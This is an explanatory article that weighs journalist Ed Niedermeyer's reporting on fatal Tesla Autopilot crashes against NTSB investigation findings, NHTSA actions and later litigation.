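# Ed Niedermeyer's reporting on fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes and the NTSB findings

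## Niedermeyer, Autopilot and the two US safety agencies

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance package. It combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering and requires the driver to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Two early deaths, Joshua Brown's in Florida in May 2016 and Walter Huang's in California in March 2018, shaped the American debate about Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both crashes and criticised Tesla's design as well as the drivers' inattention.

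Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist who covers the car industry, goes further, arguing that Tesla sold a system bound to make drivers inattentive and then blamed them for their inattention. Tesla says that it plainly tells drivers to stay alert and that Autopilot makes driving safer.

### Niedermeyer's career and books

Niedermeyer started by covering the collapse and bailout of General Motors and Chrysler in 2008, and became editor-in-chief of The Truth About Cars, an industry blog. In 2016 he was editing a smaller site, Daily Kanban, with Bertel Schmitt. By August 2019, when he gave an interview to Lean Blog, he was senior editor for mobility technology at the car site The Drive and a host of the Autonocast, a podcast about automated vehicles.

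Niedermeyer became interested in Tesla through a station the company had announced in California's Central Valley, where a machine would swap a car's empty battery for a full one. The state was subsidising the idea. He drove there on Memorial Day weekend in 2015. In a 2022 Current Affairs interview, *Exposing the Fraudulence of Elon Musk and Tesla*, he recalled finding the station closed to the public, long queues at the ordinary chargers, and extra chargers running off diesel generators. Tesla's reaction to his questions struck him as so cynical that he assumed there was more to find, and he has worked from that assumption since.

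Niedermeyer's first book, *Ludicrous*, came out in August 2019. Its publisher, BenBella Books, describes it as an account of the gap between Tesla's popular image and its daily reality, above all in the factory, where Tesla rejected the slow, defect-averse habits of older carmakers. The publisher also promises an explanation of Tesla's "ultimate downfall", but that downfall has not happened. Niedermeyer told Current Affairs that he had expected Tesla's value to fall back towards what he took to be reality, and that this was where he got the story wrong. His record on Tesla's finances is therefore a poor guide to his record on its cars, which needs to be checked separately.

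The second book, *Elon Take the Wheel: The Danger and Delusion of Tesla's Self-Driving Technology*, appeared on 1 December 2026. According to its publisher, BenBella Books, the book argues that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has promised self-driving cars for nearly a decade while the technology kept running into its limits, and that regulators, financial markets and the press all failed to confront the human and financial risks. Interviewers have been blunter than the publisher. On the podcast *Left Anchor*, Cooper (2026) introduced the book as showing that Musk's approach was "fundamentally dishonest, impossible, and highly dangerous from the start", and recommended it to "Elon haters". The summary of an interview two days later, Tech Won't Save Us' *Elon Musk's Autopilot Put Profit Before Safety* (2026), also says that Musk rushed out new features to lift Tesla's share price. Both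 programmes are friendly to the author, and neither summary includes Tesla's side.

Niedermeyer is not a neutral observer. He appeared on an earlier podcast episode titled "Tesla is a Fraud" (The War on Cars, *Episode 88*), and he has used the word "fraud" many times, mostly about the "Full Self-Driving" option. But he credits Tesla for the design of its cars and for its charging network. He told Lean Blog that, whether one thought Tesla good or bad, it mattered as a test of what a Silicon Valley company could and could not do in the car business.

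He also has a professional stake in automated driving. He is program director of the Ride AI Summit, which his publisher calls the "premier gathering" of leaders in the field, and a consulting producer of the documentary film *Musk*. The summit job ties part of his work to an industry that includes Tesla's competitors. In the Current Affairs interview, he praised what he called the legitimate autonomous-vehicle companies for training their test drivers over weeks or months, and he worried that Tesla would destroy the public trust those companies depend on. He judges Tesla by its rivals' standards and wants their technology to succeed, though this doesn't make him wrong about a given crash.

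### Tesla's attack of June 2016

Tesla has accused Niedermeyer of something worse than partiality, in a dispute that began over a suspension part, not Autopilot. According to *Tesla Calls Allegations It Tried to Cover Up Model S Suspension Flaw* (Brown, 2016), Daily Kanban ran a story by Niedermeyer on 8 June 2016 about the owner of a 2013 Model S who had heard a loud clank at low speed and lost control of the steering. A front wheel assembly had come away from the arm above it. The warranty had run out, and the repair would cost $3,100. Tesla offered to pay half if the owner signed a "Goodwill Agreement" requiring him to keep the payment and the incident confidential. Niedermeyer called this a "potential assault" on the right of owners to report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

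Tesla replied the next day in a blog post entitled "A Grain of Salt", which Electric Cars Report's *Tesla responds to Model S suspension failure allegations* (2016) reprinted. Tesla spent most of the post disputing the facts. It said that the ball joint had rusted in a way it had seen on no other car, and that the car had covered more than 70,000 miles and its owner lived down a long dirt road. It also said that the agreement never mentioned NHTSA and that it would never ask a customer to keep quiet to a government agency. Tesla named Niedermeyer as "the blogger who fabricated this issue" and as the writer of "Tesla Death Watch", a series that began counting the days until Tesla's end in May 2008. It also asked whether he or his associates stood to gain from a fall in the share price and pointed to several billion dollars in bets against the stock, but offered no evidence that he had placed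 one.

Niedermeyer answered with a formal declaration that he had never owned Tesla shares or derivatives and did not plan to ("never did own, nor do I own, nor do I plan to own"). Schmitt made one as well. *FREEDOM OF THE PRESS IN THE “DIE, YOU SCUM!” AGE* (DeLorenzo, 2016), a column that vehemently takes their side, quotes the wording.

The charge of fabrication does not fit the dates. NHTSA said it had learned of the "troublesome nondisclosure agreement" a month before the article and had immediately told Tesla that any language discouraging owners from contacting the agency was unacceptable. Reuters' *Tesla to Clarify How Customers May Disclose Problems* (2016) reported that by 10 June Tesla had agreed to revise the wording and NHTSA was satisfied.

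The evidence on the suspension itself was more favorable to Tesla. Musk announced that NHTSA had found no safety concern. The Truth About Cars, Niedermeyer's former site, judged in *Ball Joints Out of Whack at Tesla and Daily Kanban* (2016) that the damage looked like contamination by water and salt, which usually follows a torn rubber boot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Model S investigated for suspension problems* traced the uproar largely to one unhappy owner and one journalist. In 2023, a press investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Tesla Lied To Customers, Blaming Them For Shoddy Parts* (2023) concluded from company records that Tesla had denied some suspension and steering problems to regulators. Teslarati carried Tesla's reply that the reporters had cherry-picked. The later reporting lends weight to Niedermeyer's general suspicion, but it cannot show what broke on the car in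 the 2016 case.

It is fair, to some extent, to hold the "Death Watch" against Niedermeyer. *'Tesla death watch'* (Boyer, 2024) credits the series to The Truth About Cars and not to any one writer, but Niedermeyer later ran that site. He has also overstated his own grievance. He told Current Affairs that Tesla never addresses the substance of criticism and always attacks the critic, and cited the company's 2016 post as an example. That post spends several paragraphs on rust, mileage and the state of NHTSA's inquiry before it discusses him.

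### How Autopilot worked from 2015 to 2018

Tesla switched on automatic steering in its customers' cars through a software update in October 2015. Autopilot then combined two functions, cruise control and Autosteer. The cruise control held the speed the driver had chosen and slowed the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Autosteer used a camera to find the lane markings and kept the car between them. The driver engaged Autosteer with a stalk beside the wheel and could cancel it by braking or turning the wheel firmly. Cars built before October 2016 relied on one forward camera, a radar and image-recognition technology from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. Later cars had eight cameras and Tesla's own software.

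Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was a separate system that worked whether or not Autopilot was on. It applied the brakes when the sensors indicated an imminent collision. It was meant to reduce the force of an impact, and Tesla did not promise that it would prevent one. The distinction matters because a crash may involve two failures, with the cruise control not slowing for an obstacle and AEB not braking for it.

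Everything else was up to the driver, who had to keep hands on the wheel, watch the road, and notice when the car was about to do something wrong. To check this, Tesla used a sensor in the steering system that measured torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If the sensor registered no torque for a period that could last minutes, the instrument panel displayed a message to hold the wheel. A chime followed, then a more insistent one, and if the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down. From September 2016, a driver who ignored repeated warnings also lost the use of Autosteer until the car was parked.

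The sensor measured only force on the steering wheel. A driver reading a phone could register as attentive by resting one hand on the wheel, while a driver watching the road could get a warning for touching it too lightly. A camera pointed at the driver's face would have come closer to measuring attention. According to Niedermeyer, who cited *The Wall Street Journal*, Tesla employees asked for better monitoring of this kind and Musk refused because of the cost.

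Engineers grade such systems from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed at the same time while a human supervises and remains responsible. A Level 4 car needs no human to step in as long as it stays within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for, such as a mapped part of one city or motorways in dry weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits. A Level 2 system also has an operational design domain, and the manufacturer can either block the system from operating outside it or leave the choice to the driver.

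Niedermeyer's first objection is to Level 2 automation itself. He says Google tested a very similar product in 2012, also called AutoPilot, and saw the people who were meant to supervise it put on make-up, eat, and get out their laptops. Google decided not to sell it and to work towards Level 4 instead, while Tesla went ahead with its own system. He also objects that Tesla's checks on drivers were weak and that it let them use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. He says the NTSB found that both problems played a part in fatal crashes.

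"Full Self-Driving" is a different product from Autopilot, though buyers have often confused the two. Tesla began selling it as an extra in October 2016, years before it could deliver most of what the name implied. The later version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), makes turns and handles traffic lights on city streets, but a driver must still watch the road, so it is also Level 2. Niedermeyer uses the word fraud mainly for this option, because Musk promised a car that could drive itself anywhere. In January 2026 Tesla withdrew Autopilot from new cars in the United States and Canada, leaving them with only the cruise control. Buyers there who wanted automatic steering had to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Cars already on the road kept Autopilot.

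### What the NTSB and NHTSA can do

The two agencies look for different things in the same crash. NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, examines whether a vehicle violates a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually intervenes later, when complaints or crashes accumulate. Its staff screen the reports, may open a "preliminary evaluation", and may then move to a deeper engineering analysis. The 2016 suspension affair never reached a preliminary evaluation. If NHTSA finds a defect, it can press the company to recall the cars and, as a last resort, order a recall.

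A driver's misuse of a system does not automatically clear the manufacturer. In September 2016, NHTSA warned in enforcement guidance that a partly automated system may be an unreasonable risk if its design does not account for distracted drivers who have to retake control. Whether Autopilot posed such a risk depended on a judgement about how much inattention Tesla should have expected.

The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation and investigates why crashes happen. It selects a small number of road crashes, spends a year or more on each, and examines everything that might have played a part, including the driver, the car, the road, the company and the regulator. It then votes on a "probable cause", a formal statement of why the crash occurred, often followed by contributing factors. A probable cause can name both a driver's inattention and a carmaker's design. It is not a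 verdict of guilt, and federal law keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

The NTSB issues recommendations but cannot order a recall, fine anyone or write a rule. The Department of Transportation must reply to the recommendations it receives but need not comply, and private companies can ignore theirs. So NHTSA could close its inquiry into Brown's crash without finding a defect, in a report that also credited Autosteer with a 40 percent fall in crashes, while the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the same crash. The two findings are compatible because a design can help to cause a crash without meeting a regulator's test for a defect.

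The NTSB has few staff and relies on outsiders for technical help. Under its party system, it invites organisations with relevant knowledge, often including the manufacturer, to join the fact-finding. Tesla supplied engineers and helped investigators read the data that its cars record. A party can submit proposed findings, but it takes no part in the Board's analysis or vote, cannot send lawyers to represent it in the investigation, and must not publish investigative information without permission. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the inquiry into Huang's death because the company had released such information. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw so that it could speak in public.

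## The Williston crash and the roads where Autopilot could be used

Only Tesla had the software to read the data stored in Joshua Brown's car, so the NTSB depended on the company to retrieve it. The data went back 42 hours. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) uses it, along with a survey of the road and one witness's account, to trace Brown's last drive almost second by second.

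### The crash of 7 May 2016

Brown, who was 40 and ran a small technology company, had finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and was driving his 2015 Model S to the next one in North Carolina. He began on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider, and turned onto US Highway 27A. The highway has two lanes each way and a wide median, but it is not "limited-access", the term for a road that traffic can join and leave only by ramps. Side roads and driveways open onto it, and vehicles turning left cross the oncoming lanes.

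At 4:36 p.m., in clear, dry weather near Williston, an oncoming truck turned left towards a side road, and its trailer crossed Brown's path. The Tesla struck the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and passed underneath, losing its roof. It continued for about 910 feet, going through two wire fences and hitting a utility pole. Brown died, and the truck driver was unhurt. Neither Brown nor the car had braked or steered away. Brown's last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash.

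The two drivers had time to see each other. The road comes over a crest 1,132 feet before the junction, and a car at 74 mph takes 10.4 seconds to cover that distance. The NTSB report gave 10.4 seconds as the most time either driver could have had to see the other, although Fortune (2017) quoted the agency as saying "at least 10 seconds" at its public hearing. Brown had less time to recognise a threat, because a witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn. But the witness thought the car would need to slow down, and the NTSB concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

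### Why the car did not brake

Tesla had designed its collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, not a trailer broadside across the road. With the cruise control on, AEB could also respond to an object that the camera could not classify, but only if the radar detected it too. The data showed no sign that the car had detected the trailer as any kind of object. The cruise control therefore kept the car's speed steady, the collision warning did not sound and AEB did not brake.

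Nothing had malfunctioned, and other manufacturers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its AEB systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to crossing targets. Tesla's braking was no worse than Mercedes's in these tests, but that doesn't explain why Autopilot would run at 74 mph on a road where trucks could cross.

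Tesla's software applied a different rule from the one in its owner's manual. The manual said that Autosteer was only for "highways and limited-access roads" and, in another passage, for roads with entry and exit ramps. The software gave more weight to whether a road had a central divider. It classed State Road 24 as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit there. It classed US 27A as "preferred" and would have let Brown set a speed of up to 90 mph. Drivers could use Autosteer on either road if the car detected adequate lane markings.

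Tesla could already have restricted Autopilot by road type, because the car used satellite positioning, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs to work out what kind of road it was on. But blocking Autopilot only on "non-preferred" roads would have prevented Brown from using it on State Road 24 and still let him turn it back on when he reached US 27A, where he died. To block it there too, Tesla would have had to program in the manual's stricter test of limited access.

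### Brown's hands on the wheel

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the steering-torque check detected Brown's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. The longest hands-off interval was nearly six minutes. The car displayed its hold-the-wheel message seven times and went on to the first chime six times, but never reached the second, louder chime.

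Brown responded before each warning sequence ran out, then took his hands off the wheel again. Each response reset the sequence, and Tesla had set no limit on the number of resets. Above 45 mph, the software on his car waited between one and five minutes before displaying the first message. Brown could therefore satisfy the system while barely touching the wheel. Headlines based on these numbers, such as The Truth About Cars' *Tesla's Autopilot Alerted Driver to Retake Wheel Seven Times Prior to Fatal Crash* (2017), can easily give the false impression that he ignored the warnings until the crash.

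The same data are weaker evidence about where he was looking, since a driver can watch the road with his hands off the wheel. The stronger evidence of inattention is that he did nothing as the trailer crossed in front of him.

### The NTSB's probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB adopted its report on 12 September 2017. It identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with Brown's inattention. It attributed that inattention, which left Brown without any reaction to the truck, to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed to this overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against.

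The NTSB treated Autopilot's failure to detect the truck as a known limit of the technology, not as the cause of the collision, and criticised Tesla for relying on the driver to remember that limit. Investigators could not determine why Brown was inattentive. They concluded that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not follow it.

Less is known about the truck driver, partly because he refused to be interviewed. A blood test showed that he had used marijuana, but the NTSB could not establish whether it had impaired him. He made many calls while driving that day, the last ending about 25 minutes before the crash. Florida police cited him for failing to yield.

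The NTSB addressed two of the recommendations to Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo. It asked them to build in safeguards limiting each system to the conditions they had designed it for, and to find a more effective way to detect whether drivers were engaged and alert those who were not. It described systems from Toyota, Volvo and Cadillac that tracked the driver's eyes or head, but it did not call for cameras. Tesla and several of its competitors still relied on steering torque.

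The NTSB also wanted NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had installed the road limits. Other recommendations concerned the reporting of miles driven with automation on, and crash data, which outsiders could not analyse without the manufacturer's help.

In a statement to ABC News, carried by Good Morning America, Tesla said it appreciated the analysis and would evaluate the recommendations. It promised to remain "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot was not a fully self-driving technology. Tesla had already shortened the permitted hands-off time in its September 2016 update, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

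Board member Christopher Hart thought a clearer manual would not have been enough. In a concurring statement, he pointed out that US 27A was "arguably a highway", so the manual's warning was ambiguous, and that very few owners read the manual anyway. He also objected to the name "Autopilot" because the public might conclude that the car needed no attention. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined his statement. They were two of the four members who adopted the report, but their criticism of the name does not appear among the Board's findings.

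### The Brown family's statement

In a statement released the day before the hearing by their lawyers, Landskroner Grieco Merriman (2017), Brown's family said that they had often heard the car blamed for killing their son, and that this was "simply not the case". They described a small window of time in which neither Brown nor the car had noticed the truck. They argued that new technology had already saved many lives, and they took pride in the improvements Tesla had made after Brown's death.

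The family also said that Brown had responded to the car's prompts, and the data support this. Their claim of a "small window" is harder to reconcile with a sight line of up to ten seconds. The statement is useful evidence of how Brown talked about his car and what he valued, but it can't settle whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that road, which the family did not address directly.

### Niedermeyer's article of July 2016

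Niedermeyer wrote about the crash in The Daily Beast in July 2016, more than a year before the NTSB reached its conclusions. He spent much of the article criticizing the fatality figures Musk had quoted, and the rest arguing that Tesla had led customers to expect a car that drove itself. Musk said in 2013 that Autopilot would handle "90 percent of miles driven" by 2016, and by mid-2014 he was promising investors that it would cover all motorway driving "from onramp to exit" within 12 months of its release.

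According to Niedermeyer, Tesla was protecting its high-tech image against Google, which had shown a car without human controls in 2014. Tesla also had a financial reason to appear ahead. Morgan Stanley raised its target for Tesla's share price by 90 percent in 2015 because it expected Musk to lead the industry into an "autonomous utopia". Niedermeyer wrote that large carmakers were developing monitors to stop drivers from relying too heavily on systems like Autopilot, while Tesla had gone without one and blamed its customers when something went wrong.

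Brown was his main example. Niedermeyer wrote that Brown "clearly believed that Autopilot was 'autonomous'", and cited the description of a video that Musk had shared on Twitter. Jalopnik's *Man Killed In Self-Driving Tesla Recorded Video Of Autopilot Saving Him* reproduces that description. Brown was describing a single swerve when he wrote that Autopilot had "saved the car autonomously" as a truck moved into his lane. In a Facebook post the previous November, he had written that his Tesla was "not an autonomous driving car", and his family said he repeatedly made the same point in his videos.

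Niedermeyer was therefore wrong to call the belief clear, but the video description contains better evidence for his general concern than the word he picked out. Brown admitted that he had not been watching the side the truck came from, and explained that "Tessy", his name for the car, "was on duty with autopilot engaged". He knew that the car was not autonomous and still left part of the watching to it. The NTSB's term, overreliance, describes this better than a mistaken belief that the car could drive itself. Brown's knowledge also weakens the argument about marketing, since plainer advertising might have made little difference to a man who was already telling other people to pay attention.

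The worst detail in Niedermeyer's article is its claim that Brown's faith in Autopilot was so great that "he was reportedly watching a DVD" when he crashed. The Truth About Cars traced the story to the truck driver and reported that no evidence had emerged to support it. NTSB investigators examined Brown's phone, two laptops and other devices and found no evidence that he had been using any of them, though damage left the results for the phone and one laptop inconclusive. Brown's family said the car contained no device that could play a film. That is hard to reconcile with the laptop investigators found in it, but there is still no good reason to believe the DVD story. The word "reportedly" was accurate in July 2016, but an unconfirmed report was a weak basis for a claim about how much Brown trusted Autopilot.

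Niedermeyer was more reliable on the technology. He reported that Mobileye, Tesla's supplier, had said its current system was not designed to prevent a crash with a vehicle moving across the road, and the NTSB later found that this was true of the whole car. His complaint about driver monitoring also anticipated one of the NTSB's two design criticisms, but he did not anticipate the other, which concerned where Autopilot could be used. He noted that owners were supposed to use it only on divided freeways without cross traffic, but he used the point to show that Musk's safety comparison was unfair and did not ask why Tesla let them use it elsewhere.

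In *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, Niedermeyer (2019) wrote that the NTSB had found "two fundamental design issues which contributed to Brown's death". He named them as insufficient monitoring of the driver and the lack of hard limits on where the system would work. The NTSB's report does include both as contributing factors. He left out the two elements of the probable cause, which were the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention. He was criticising NHTSA for its inaction on Autopilot, so the design findings were the relevant ones. But a reader who knew the case only from that sentence would think that the NTSB had blamed Tesla alone.

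### Delray Beach and Key Largo

Two Florida crashes in 2019 further tested the argument for limiting the roads where Autopilot can be used. No article by Niedermeyer on either crash could be found, and the comparison here is not his.

On 1 March 2019 Jeremy Banner was driving a Model 3 near Delray Beach, on another divided highway with cross traffic, when a truck pulled out of a private driveway and across his lanes. His car went under the trailer at about 69 mph and he died. The car had newer cameras and Tesla's own software in place of Mobileye's, but neither Autopilot nor AEB slowed it. In its 2020 report, the NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such limits.

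Banner had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds. Tesla stressed that he had not used it at any other time on that drive. This weakens the charge that Autopilot had lulled him over a long journey, but not the case for limiting the roads where it can be used. Few warning systems that monitor a driver's hands would have intervened within eight seconds. If Autosteer had been unavailable on that highway, Banner would have been steering for himself, although he might still have failed to see the truck.

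The Key Largo crash is less straightforward. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Quimbee's summary of the court case, adds that this was a two-lane country road and that the car had detected both the stop sign and the Tahoe. Unlike Brown's car, then, it had detected the obstacle.

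The case went to trial in Miami in July 2025. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, testified for the plaintiffs that Tesla could have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads with geofencing, which limits where a function is available based on the car's location. McGee told the court that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and had taken his eyes off the road. The company said that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

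A geofence would have denied McGee automatic steering, but it would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. It could have prevented the crash only if, without Autopilot, he would have left the phone on the floor. That is plausible, since a driver who has to steer has more reason to look up, but it is a judgement about what he would have done. The drivers at Delray Beach and Williston were not overriding the system.

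In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million and the punitive damages at another $200 million. The division of blame does not show how much weight the jurors gave geofencing. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

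Tesla's supporters filed their briefs that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to any legal duty to fit "non-standard automotive features". That argument could protect a carmaker whose rivals also didn't limit the roads where their systems could be used. The Chamber's case page still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

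## Mountain View, parked fire trucks and the check on driver attention

Walter Huang crashed on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, the kind of freeway Tesla had designed Autopilot for, so a rule keeping the system off unsuitable roads would not have saved him. The main issues in his case are what Autopilot did there and how the car checked whether he was watching the road.

### Walter Huang's last eight seconds

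Huang, a 38-year-old engineer at Apple, was driving his 2017 Model X to work on the morning of 23 March 2018. He was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane. Ahead, the leftmost lane split off towards State Route 85. A paved wedge called a gore area separated the two lanes, with a concrete barrier at its far end.

Autopilot had been on continuously for nearly 19 minutes. Fortune (2018) reports that eight seconds before the crash, the car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph, and that a second later it began to steer left. At a fork like this one, the lane's left line splits in two. Autosteer appears to have followed the branch for the exit, which led the car out of its lane and into the wedge.

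Four seconds before the crash, the car was no longer following another vehicle. The cruise control then accelerated, as it would on any open road, towards the speed Huang had set, which was 75 mph according to Carscoops. The car went from 62 mph to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds. The data in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018) show no braking or attempt to swerve.

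By Tesla's measure, Huang was a fairly attentive driver until just before his fatal crash. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the steering-torque check detected his hands three times in the final minute, for a total of 34 seconds, but not in the last six seconds. The car had shown him two visual warnings and sounded one chime, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. Joshua Brown's car had detected his hands for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes.

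The driver was probably looking at his phone. Its records showed that a strategy game was active during the drive, but not whether he was holding the phone. A headline from the public broadcaster KQED said he was playing the game, but in its probable cause finding the NTSB said only that the game "likely" distracted him.

Huang had told his wife and a friend that Autopilot had previously steered towards the same barrier. Tesla later used this against him, and it does make his inattention there harder to excuse. But it also suggests that the error was repeatable, and that a driver who knows about a flaw may still not be watching when it recurs.

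### Autopilot's place in the probable cause

At Williston, the NTSB had treated the car's failure to detect the truck as a known limit of the technology, and its statement of probable cause began with the truck driver. Nobody pulled out in front of Huang, and the probable cause in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* begins with Autopilot, which steered the car "into a highway gore area due to system limitations". Next is Huang's failure to respond, which the Board attributed to likely distraction and to overreliance on Autopilot. The Board listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

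California's road authorities share responsibility for how badly he was hurt. A crash attenuator, a metal cushion that crumples to absorb an impact, should have shielded the end of the barrier. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, according to FenderBender's *Tesla Crash Prompts New Safety Recommendations* (2020), and the state had not repaired it. The driver in that earlier crash survived. The NTSB blamed the Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage and the transportation department for slow maintenance.

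### Tesla's statement about Huang

On 10 April 2018, while the investigation was under way, Tesla said that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that Huang had not been paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". It added that he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that location and had used it there anyway. The car had given warnings a quarter of an hour before the crash, but the NTSB reported none in the moments before it. Tesla's statement gave the false impression that the warnings were related to the barrier. It also omitted that Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier.

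The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation in a letter dated 12 April. Tesla replied that the agency cared more about headlines than safety. Huang's family sued. Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, as the trial was about to begin, so no jury divided the blame between Huang, Tesla and the state.

Niedermeyer discussed Huang in a 2022 interview with Current Affairs, whose transcript garbles the name as "Walter Wong". He said that Tesla and its fans blamed Huang and Brown for choosing to be distracted, and that the NTSB disagreed. He said that watching an automated system for rare mistakes is a "vigilance task", which is fundamentally different from driving and which people are poorly suited to. He argued that everyone put in that position will eventually lose focus, so there is "no moral or skill factor" in it.

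Considerable research supports the first part of that argument. But the NTSB included the driver's inattention in the probable cause of each crash, alongside the design that encouraged it. The claim that inattention is inevitable and blameless is Niedermeyer's own, and he should not have attributed it to the Board.

### Why a Tesla could drive into a parked fire truck

Two months before Huang's death, on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S hit the back of a fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, near Los Angeles. The truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane with its lights flashing, because of a collision on the other side of the freeway. Nobody was in the truck, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries, so investigators could question him as well as read the car's data.

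The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reports that the Tesla was traveling at about 21 mph behind a large SUV or pickup. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved right to go around the fire truck. The Tesla's cruise control, set to 80 mph, no longer detected a vehicle to follow and accelerated. The car detected a stationary object and sounded a warning only 0.49 seconds before impact. The automatic emergency braking system did not apply the brakes, and the car hit the truck at 31 mph.

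The cruise control's radar easily detects a moving car because its speed differs from that of its surroundings. A stopped truck's echo looks much like that of a sign or bridge, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so engineers have tended to discount stationary echoes unless something else confirms the danger. Tesla told the NTSB that automatic emergency braking needed the radar and camera data to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. In Culver City, the vehicle in front had also hidden the fire truck until the last few seconds.

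Other manufacturers had the same difficulty. Several models did badly when Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, tested them with stationary vehicles. Tesla's manual warned of the problem, especially above 50 mph, but this driver had not read the manual and was travelling at under 25 mph.

The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with his hand resting on his knee and touching the wheel. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone, which he denied. In 29 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds but gave no warning, because traffic had slowed to below 25 mph and at low speed the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel. Earlier alerts had only prompted him to touch the wheel, which stopped them.

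After Williston, the NTSB had already called torque "a poor surrogate" for attention, because driving is mainly a visual task. It was harsher on Tesla in its Culver City finding, which listed Autopilot's design as part of the probable cause rather than just a contributing factor, as in Williston. The NTSB said the design "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task". The probable cause also included the driver's inattention, overreliance on Autopilot and disregard of Tesla's guidance.

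Later crashes of this type were fatal. On 29 December 2019, Derrick Monet's Model 3 hit a parked fire truck on Interstate 70 near Cloverdale, Indiana, and his 23-year-old wife, Jenna, died. In February 2023, Giovanni Mendoza died in Walnut Creek, California, when his Model S hit a fire truck shielding the scene of an earlier accident. His family has sued Tesla and says Autopilot was on.

### The recommendations Tesla did not answer

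By the time of Huang's crash, Tesla had gone six months without answering the NTSB's 2017 requests to limit where Autopilot worked and to monitor drivers better. Recipients normally reply within 90 days. The five other carmakers did, and the Board classed their replies on driver monitoring as acceptable. In February 2020 an NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that Tesla had still not formally corresponded with the officials who track recommendations.

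At an angry hearing on Huang's death that month, the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Tesla had ignored the agency, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called Autopilot "completely inadequate", according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator’s ‘Misguided’ Approach* (2020). The Board issued nine new recommendations and repeated seven old ones, according to the trade magazine ISHN. None of the new ones went to Tesla. The NTSB instead asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for defects and to require effective driver monitoring in all such cars. It also asked phone makers to lock out distracting applications while people drive.

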